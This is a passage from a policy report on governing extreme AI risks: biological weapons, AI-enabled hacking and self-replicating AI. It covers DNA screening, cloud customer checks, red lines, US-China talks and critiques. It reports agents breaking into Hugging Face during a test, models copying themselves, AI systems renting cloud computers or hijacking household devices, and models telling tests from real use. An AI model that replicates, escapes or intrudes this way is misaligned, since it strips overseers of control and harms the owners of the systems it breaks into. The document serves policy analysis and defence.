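Software that checks DNA orders against lists of known pathogens may miss new sequences designed with AI, so some proposals would act earlier, on the design tools and the data that developers train them on.

RAND has applied the companies' if-then idea to these tools. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) finds that no mechanism links safeguards to particular advances in the tools. Lee pairs specific dangerous abilities with responses that policymakers can prepare in advance. To give an invented example, a government could decide now that if a tool can design toxins that screening software misses, suppliers must update the software within a month and the tool's developer must check its users. Participants in the workshop behind RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence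 futures* strongly supported such plans.

Such a plan would help most with tools from small academic groups, which have no safety department or framework of their own. But somebody has to test the tools, preferably before publication. If a test triggers an if-then rule after people have already downloaded the tool, nobody can take it back, and the response would have to change something else, such as the screening software.

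Controls on data would work even earlier. The developers of Evo 2 trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. A user with suitable data could try to restore that knowledge, so the omission protects more if the most sensitive data are also hard to get. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra of RAND proposes tiers of access that reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Companies already keep much of their data private, so this would mainly affect universities and public institutes.

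Restricting access to these data would slow medical research, and scientists at small or foreign institutions could struggle to prove that they are legitimate, just as they do when they order DNA. Controls also can't recall data that are already public. They make most sense for new experiments that measure what makes a virus more dangerous, because funders can set the terms before the work begins.

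People who mean no harm could also cause accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and researchers at poorly funded laboratories without safety staff. Sudarshan and Hersman want developers to ask for proof of laboratory safety before giving anyone access to the riskiest biological capabilities. They also want insurers and funders to pay attention to safety. In addition, they propose a central register of accidents and near misses, and standards for automated laboratories that specify when an experiment must stop for review.

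Many of these laboratory safety measures would also hinder deliberate misuse, since a laboratory that tracks its materials is more likely to notice when some go missing. They would do little to stop an attacker who works in secret, and GovAI presents laboratory safety as a foundation for other defences rather than a substitute for them.

### Detection and vaccines

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how soon health officials notice an outbreak and how fast they can respond. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser, led a study of this at Harvard's Belfer Center. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing monitoring systems failed when tested by the COVID-19 pandemic, and calls for systems that run all the time. It also describes resilience as a deterrent, because an attack that a country can quickly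 contain is less worth attempting.

Early detection has a large effect because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every week, officials who notice an outbreak four weeks earlier face one-sixteenth as many cases. Testing sewage or samples from travellers for unfamiliar genetic material can detect a pathogen before doctors recognise a new disease, whether the pathogen came from nature, an accident or an attack.

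Vaccines take longer to develop. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and an international coalition now aims to cut that to 100 days. Even then, many people would be exposed to the virus before they could be vaccinated, so hospitals would also need protective equipment and ventilation. Deterrence is a less certain benefit, because good defences might put off a government considering an attack but not a doomsday cult.

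### Software flaws and critical infrastructure

The nearest equivalent of a vaccine against cyberattacks is fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Early access lets defenders use a model's hacking abilities to find these flaws before attackers can. Project Glasswing gave defenders such access, and Executive Order 14409 arranges it for its trusted partners. But how much it helps depends on the recipient's staff. A large software company can assign hundreds of engineers to the results, while a town's water company may have nobody to read them.

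Governments can pay for software repairs. Germany has funded the upkeep of important open-source software since 2022. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43. AI can therefore do some of the work of writing repairs, but not of installing them.

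Installing the most urgent repairs first helps a lot, because attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws. In the earlier invented example, that would be about three of the 200 flaws a month. The team there could repair 50, so it could easily fix those three if it knew which they were. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and a 2021 directive told civilian federal agencies to repair newly discovered flaws on the list within two weeks by default. However, the list can't protect a flaw's first victims, and AI may let attackers exploit a larger share of flaws.

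Infrastructure operators also need to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. They can separate the machines that run a plant from its office network, keep spare parts, and practise running the plant by hand. They can do this without knowing which AI model an attacker will use. But private companies and local authorities own most American infrastructure, and some resist federal rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, then withdrew the instruction after three states and two industry groups sued.

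Biotechnology companies are also vulnerable, because a hacker could steal sensitive biological data that scientists had agreed to restrict. The industry has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. Starks (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have the same cybersecurity agency help protect biotechnology firms and genetic data.

### Cloud providers and household devices

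When a replicating AI system tries to rent computers, the cloud provider could ask for proof of identity and refuse payment from stolen cards. The provider could also watch for a customer that opens many accounts and loads the same large model into each, then pause the machines until a person explains the activity. If providers shared details of the accounts they had closed, a banned system couldn't simply move to another company.

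In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with hacking. It had not completed the rule by the end of the year. The Senate framework from that April would also have required sellers of computing power to check their customers. Both proposals mainly targeted foreign governments and criminals training models. An AI system that was replicating itself would be running a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one, so a rule that applied only to very large customers would miss it.

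Identity checks were an obstacle for the models that UK AISI tested in 2025, but a human accomplice or a front company could pass them on an AI system's behalf, or the system might break into a verified customer's account. Small companies that rent out spare chips may check very little. Stricter checks would also make ordinary customers give up some privacy.

These checks don't cover household devices, because an AI system can take over a television box without becoming anyone's customer. If small models learn to spread this way, as Anthropic's researchers expect, governments will have to rely on the devices being hard to break into. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected products since April 2024. A European law adopted that year requires manufacturers to provide security updates, and its main duties begin in December 2027. Neither law does much about the millions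 of insecure boxes already in people's homes. Internet providers could warn the owners or cut off infected devices, but they would first have to distinguish an AI model's traffic from ordinary traffic such as film streaming.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Danger covered | Does it work against open-weight models? | Who mainly pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Biological weapons | Yes, if the attacker needs to order DNA and the software recognises it | Suppliers and their customers |
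| Limits on biological data and tools | Biological weapons | Only before the data or tools are public | Researchers, funders |
| Laboratory safety | Accidents, some misuse | Yes, in laboratories that follow the rules | Laboratories, funders |
| Detection and vaccines | Any epidemic | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Early access and faster repair | Cyberattacks, replication by hacking | Yes, if owners install repairs in time | Software makers, volunteers, users |
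| Infrastructure protection | Cyberattacks | Yes | Operators, their customers, taxpayers |
| Cloud customer checks | Replication on rented computers | Yes, but not on captured devices | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Safer household devices | Replication by hacking | Yes, for new devices | Manufacturers and buyers |

Most of these measures work against open-weight models because they don't depend on the model. Unlike most of the others, repairing software flaws helps with two of the three dangers, since both hackers and replicating systems need a way into computers. Detection and vaccines would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, so they are the safest choice for a government that doubts the forecasts. They are also expensive, and politicians find it hard to keep paying for protection against something that hasn't happened.

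AI developers pay for little of this, apart from voluntary spending such as Anthropic's fund for open-source software. New York will charge large developers for the office that supervises them, and a government could also charge them for vaccines or software repairs. But developers of free models earn little from each user, and a government may be unable to charge foreign developers.

Liability could shift more of the cost of harm to whoever is best placed to prevent it, but in biology it is hard to establish who that is. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes a project in which one company supplies the AI model, another makes the DNA and a third runs the experiment, so each knows only part of what is going on. Insurers could demand better precautions from all of them. But an infection can keep spreading across borders long after the laboratory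 has closed, and it isn't clear which country's courts would decide the case or whose insurer would pay.

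## Do governments agree across borders?

Governments agree far more on which dangers to worry about than on how to respond. National rules alone can't contain these dangers. California cannot recall a model that a Chinese company has published, and the hackers who used Claude in 2025 to target about 30 organisations probably worked for a foreign state. A replicating system could use an insecure television box in any country, and an epidemic would spread wherever people travelled.

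States also fear that restraint will help a rival. Suppose the United States and China each consider holding back their strongest models for six months of extra tests. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it falls six months behind. Neither can easily check whether the other is waiting, so both may release early even if they would prefer that both waited. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this fear in November 2026, when he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

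How much a state gives up by agreeing to limits depends on the danger. No government gains if a terrorist learns to make a biological virus. But governments want to be good at hacking, so limits on that ability are harder to negotiate. Nobody wants to lose control of an AI system, but precautions take time and computing power, and a rival that skips them might get ahead.

### Red lines

Scientists from China and the West agreed on specific limits before their governments did. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and 24 experts signed a statement. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The statement listed five "red lines" for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and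 deception (AI Safety in China, a newsletter).

On replication, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* ruled out any AI that could reproduce or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covered exact copies and new systems roughly as capable as the original or more so. The governments that met in Seoul two months later used a similar condition, "without explicit human approval or permission". China did not sign the Seoul statement, although prominent Chinese experts had already accepted almost the same limit. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were also enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

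The scientists based this limit on what a system is able to do, which evaluators can test before any harm occurs. But the limit is hard to keep. Some open-weight models have since copied themselves in tests, mostly because researchers told them to, and a model that can do this on request can probably also do it without permission. A ban on unauthorised copying would be easier to keep, but officials might learn of a violation only after the copies had spread.

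A larger campaign began at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from the leading AI companies, signed the original letter, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The organisers asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They named engineered pandemics among the dangers but left governments to decide what the limits should be. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

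*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the Security Council and the General Assembly also discussed AI that week, and that officials and industry leaders urged more international scrutiny. The General Assembly had already agreed to create a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but neither can impose rules on developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

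The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends developing red lines together with a system for monitoring incidents. Monitoring could show where a limit is too loose or where nobody is enforcing it.

### Paris and New Delhi

The summits that began at Bletchley turned to other subjects after Seoul. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that praised the safety work of the earlier summits but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

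The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement said little about extreme risks, but the United States, which has most of the leading developers, still would not sign it.

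India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was mainly about access to AI and its use in development. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, China and Britain. Leading companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which could reveal safeguards that work only in English. But the companies did not agree on common thresholds for dangerous abilities, which governments had promised in Seoul to work towards.

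The subject changed partly because of who attended. Most countries have no frontier developer, and for many of them lack of access to AI is a more immediate problem than a dangerous release. Work on extreme risks continued mostly outside the leaders' declarations. Companies published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and a network of government testing bodies, launched in November 2024, kept running joint tests. China is not a member of that network. In 2025, the members removed "safety" from the network's name.

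### China's position

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, names all three dangers. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI could help automate cyberattacks. It also considers a future in which AI systems obtain outside resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. A national standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency response centre wrote it under the country's internet regulator.

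The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty simply for ignoring it. China does have binding rules that require companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, which gives its regulators a power over releases that American and British testers lack. But those assessments concentrate on political content, discrimination and personal data, so a model could pass them and still give dangerous help with biology.

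In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and protect their systems. These commitments resemble the ones American companies made at the White House in 2023, and neither set specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further, with a framework that covers biology, hacking and self-replication.

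GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security policy centre in Geneva, cites such documents as evidence that the major powers are converging. It identifies four concerns shared by many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. South Korea and China both use a reference point near 10^26 operations for the most advanced models. The article proposes a common 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

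The similarities are real, but the article counts laws, voluntary frameworks and drafts together. Agreeing on a list also commits a government to little. When asked in November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China wants cooperation on safety to come with access to technology, whereas the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, partly for security reasons.

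### Trump and Xi

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American and Chinese officials had met once before for talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in regular contact between officials.

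The American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Bessent had named runaway AI agents as one of the risks the two sides hoped to agree on, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

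Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack unless American officials could explain it quickly. But the officials can pass on only what they know, and the company might have no legal duty to tell them. A government might also blame a runaway agent for an attack it had ordered.

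Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he hoped the two countries would also exchange standards for testing models (Phoenix TV, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the meeting. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

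Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that people should always be involved in major military actions. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement may not cover hacking, because states rarely admit that a cyberattack is a military action and often disagree about what counts as a major one.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to prevention, but it would also be harder, since the US government has so far refused to impose such duties even on its own companies.

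### Could rivalry over AI encourage biological weapons?

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during Xi's visit to Washington, Nathan Paxton argues that what governments believe about a rival's AI could matter more than what the AI can do. Most worries about AI and biology concern the models' capabilities.

Biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable, so a state needs a strong reason to want them, usually one that comes from its wider strategy. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and let suspicion in one area spread to others. American politicians and executives say that AI may become extraordinarily powerful and that China should not share its benefits. Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States might use such an advantage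 against them, and become more suspicious of its intentions in biology too. If they responded with secret defensive research, American officials might mistake it for a weapons programme.

Part of this argument has a historical precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same. In that case, though, the suspicion that drove the work was about biological weapons themselves. Paxton's further claim, that rivalry over AI can lead governments to biological weapons, is plausible, but he offers no evidence that this has happened.

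If he is right, exaggerating what a model can do in biology is itself dangerous. Excluding a rival from AI could also make it less able to build a weapon but more eager to have one. Governments could lower that risk by sharing information about safeguards, without having to share the dangerous abilities.

### A common account of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, comes closest to a shared account of the evidence among rival governments. Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. The United States supported the first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back this one.

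The report found it unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials and doing the practical work still held back biological attacks. Only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological tools had any safeguards. The report found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI for hacking, but it did not judge whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they were getting better at working alone and at telling tests from real use.

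These were reasonable conclusions in February, but much of the evidence on hacking and replication came later, including Claude Mythos Preview, the self-copying tests by Palisade and the break-in at Hugging Face. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks models could complete would have more than quadrupled by December. A yearly report can therefore settle what governments accept about the past but can't cover what the newest model does, so its authors have begun to publish shorter updates between editions.

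### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an AI safety agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham was mainly worried that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. The day before, UK AISI's leaders had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

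The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

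Together, the guardrails cover misuse and loss of control, though they do not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or replication. Broad wording made agreement easier at Bletchley and may do so again. But independent checks and incident reports would go well beyond what governments promised at Bletchley.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting could avoid a British law that conflicts with later international standards. But it also means Britain is asking other countries to accept checks it does not yet require of developers at home.

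Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which normally decides by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text. UK AISI is due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

### What could countries verify?

Some promises under such an agreement would be much easier to check than others. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and satellites can photograph them. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to see whether the developer had described it truthfully. They would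 need access to the chips, and the method would miss models trained on unregistered chips.

Inspectors could also check that a released model is the one that experts tested. A developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from a model's weights, and any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints of the tested and released models without taking a copy of the weights, as long as they could watch the calculation. Matching fingerprints would not prove that the tests were good enough, and governments would be reluctant to show a rival their hardest test questions about weapons or hacking.

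Open-weight models are the easiest to examine because any government can download and test them without permission. American officials can therefore learn more about China's strongest published models than Chinese officials can about GPT-6.2 Astra. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as results from a testing body that both countries trust.

Incident reports are harder to verify. The victim of a break-in may disclose it, as Hugging Face did, but if a model deceives its developer inside the company's own network, perhaps only the company will know. Protecting employees who report problems to an international body would help, at least in countries where they could report safely.

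Secret biological work would be the hardest to detect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and talks to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Much of the laboratory work is the same for a vaccine as for a weapon. Using AI in that work leaves little for an inspector to see, particularly if the scientists run an open-weight model on their own computers.

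## Do these risks deserve the attention they get?

Since 2023, governments have set up testing institutes, held summits and passed laws largely because of extreme AI risks. Some critics say this focus takes attention away from harms AI already causes, or that the companies selling the models had too much influence over it. Others think more dangers should count as extreme risks.

### Present harms

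In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. Today's risks include fraud, discrimination and job loss. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers. But the Lords listed cyberattacks among the near-term risks, so at least one of the three dangers is also a present harm.

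Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risks from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits, or to read none. The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

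A person can worry about both extreme AI risks and present harms more easily than a small government office can work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence that concern about existential risk does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looked at policy and public debate, and concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported. It found that attention to present harms had held steady or grown while people also discussed existential risk.

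American legislation fits that finding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, and the only federal one is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. The only measure on frontier models was a Connecticut provision protecting employees who report problems, although Illinois legislators had passed a broader bill.

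Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado greatly weakened its 2024 law. Pressure from the Trump administration, which has threatened to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, is a more plausible cause than a shift towards extreme risks. The states passed so little about extreme risks that such a shift is unlikely to explain the change.

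The best evidence that extreme risks draw attention away from other harms comes from Britain. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In 2025 ministers took bias out of its remit. The same article quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

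The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). The new remit also includes some present harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Politics may explain the change just as well as priorities do, since ministers announced it the same week Vance criticised AI safety in Paris. Still, an institute with limited staff dropped one subject and kept the others, which is the kind of trade-off the critics feared.

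### How much evidence governments should wait for

Another objection is that AI may add little to dangers that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the same standard that the US Commerce Department used that July. Their method has six steps, which fraudulent emails can illustrate:

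1. Specify the threat, such as criminals using an open-weight model to write convincing emails.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without the model.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the fraud that gets through.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies, including work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to measure the marginal risk. Many disagreements arose because researchers had examined different steps. For example, one study might show that a model writes good fraudulent emails, while another shows that filters catch them.

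In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and at a pace that institutions can influence. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same email could be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore think the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, software fixes and checks on DNA orders.

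The usual reply is that proof may come too late. *Big bang, low bar* relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose that DNA screening costs $100 million a year and an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion. Screening then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in 10,000. No trial could measure a change that small. Even the largest laboratory trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

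The weakness of this reasoning is that it depends on someone's estimate of the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and research could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

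The astronomers, however, had seven years and knew which measurements they needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* suggests asking whether the evidence that would change someone's mind will arrive in time to act. For biology, the answer has so far been discouraging, because laboratory trials take so long that companies release much stronger models before the results appear.

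The two sides disagree less about DNA screening than about restricting models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support screening, software repair and other ways to make society more resilient. They set a higher bar for "extraordinary" measures, which act on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

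By that definition, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models a month later was extraordinary in all three respects. SB 53 is much less extraordinary, because a legislature passed it and it mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report his view that it is not, because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies keeping some products off the market. They reply that restrictions delay the wide availability of similar abilities by a few months at most. That is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software.

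### How the expectations have fared

Hacking is the risk on which events have differed most from what the sceptics expected. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think widespread AI-enabled attacks may be possible soon and that governments should act urgently. Predictions of a catastrophe have not come true either. Both sides were partly right about the remedy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, as those who favour restrictions would want, and used the time to help defenders repair software, as Kapoor and Narayanan would want.

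The evidence on biology is harder to judge. In July 2023, Amodei forecast that models might supply all the missing knowledge for an attack within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. By then, models had outscored virologists on a written test, which counts against the sceptics' view that AI only repeats what is easy to find. But no published trial had shown that a model could help beginners complete the whole process. The trials used older models, so the forecast might have come true without anyone being able to show it.

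On loss of control, *AI as Normal Technology* called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discussed. It argued that organisations would trust a system with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the paper, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

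They also argue that these incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. That is reassuring about the agents people caught, but an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the evidence, so the known cases can't show how common such agents are.

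### Who set the agenda

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It funded them through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to support licences that favour established companies.

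This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. A licence could favour large companies even if nobody intended it to. If compliance costs $5 million per model, it adds 0.5% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on training, but 50% to the costs of one spending $10 million.

Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Outside organisations have long paid for experts to work in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. Open Philanthropy's funding also did not guarantee alarming results. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and in January 2024 a RAND trial found no clear effect of chatbots on planning a biological attack.

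The companies have taken different positions on regulation, which doesn't fit a simple plan to shut out competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the federal law it proposed in 2026 would not let officials block a release. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and later asked for stronger rules and for outside assessors that developers do not control. Companies also respond that they warn about their models' abilities because they see those abilities first.

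A company can benefit from warnings about extreme risks without wanting strict rules. Saying that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and debate about future catastrophes may draw attention away from questions about the products people use now. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field mainly by catastrophic harm from future systems and argues for a definition with no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

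Security work is also a business. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* linked the British institute's new focus to AI companies' plans to supply models for national security. When the British technology ministry announced the change, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests (DSIT, 2025). A government that hopes to use a company's products has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, although UK AISI has since published many alarming results.

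The companies' conflict of interest matters more for some dangers than for others. For hacking, UK AISI built its own tests and can check a company's claims. For replication, much of the evidence comes from universities and nonprofits working with open-weight models. The evidence is weakest for biological weapons, because only the companies can see what their customers ask, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of its five cases.

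### What the list leaves out

Some critics accept the three dangers but think the list is too short. Replication is only one way to lose control of an AI system, and MIRI complained in 2024 that the Senate framework left out even replication. A system could also deceive its operators or sabotage its developer's work without copying itself. Such cases are hard to add partly because the concept of loss of control rests on "surprisingly weak foundations", as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found. Even authors who discuss it at length often do not first define control.

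*AI as Normal Technology* argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic risks. These harms result from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, so testing a model's abilities would not reveal them. Such tests can also miss the risk of accidents, for example when a hospital relies on a system for decisions it handles badly.

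Governments can deal with many of these problems in other ways, such as competition law, labour law and medical regulation. A testing institute can reasonably leave them to others, provided that somebody does the work. But measures against extreme risks can worsen one of these problems, the concentration of power, if they allow only a few companies and agencies to use the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tension inescapable, because wide access helps people defend themselves but would be dangerous if AI systems became uncontrollable.

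### How specialists rank the dangers

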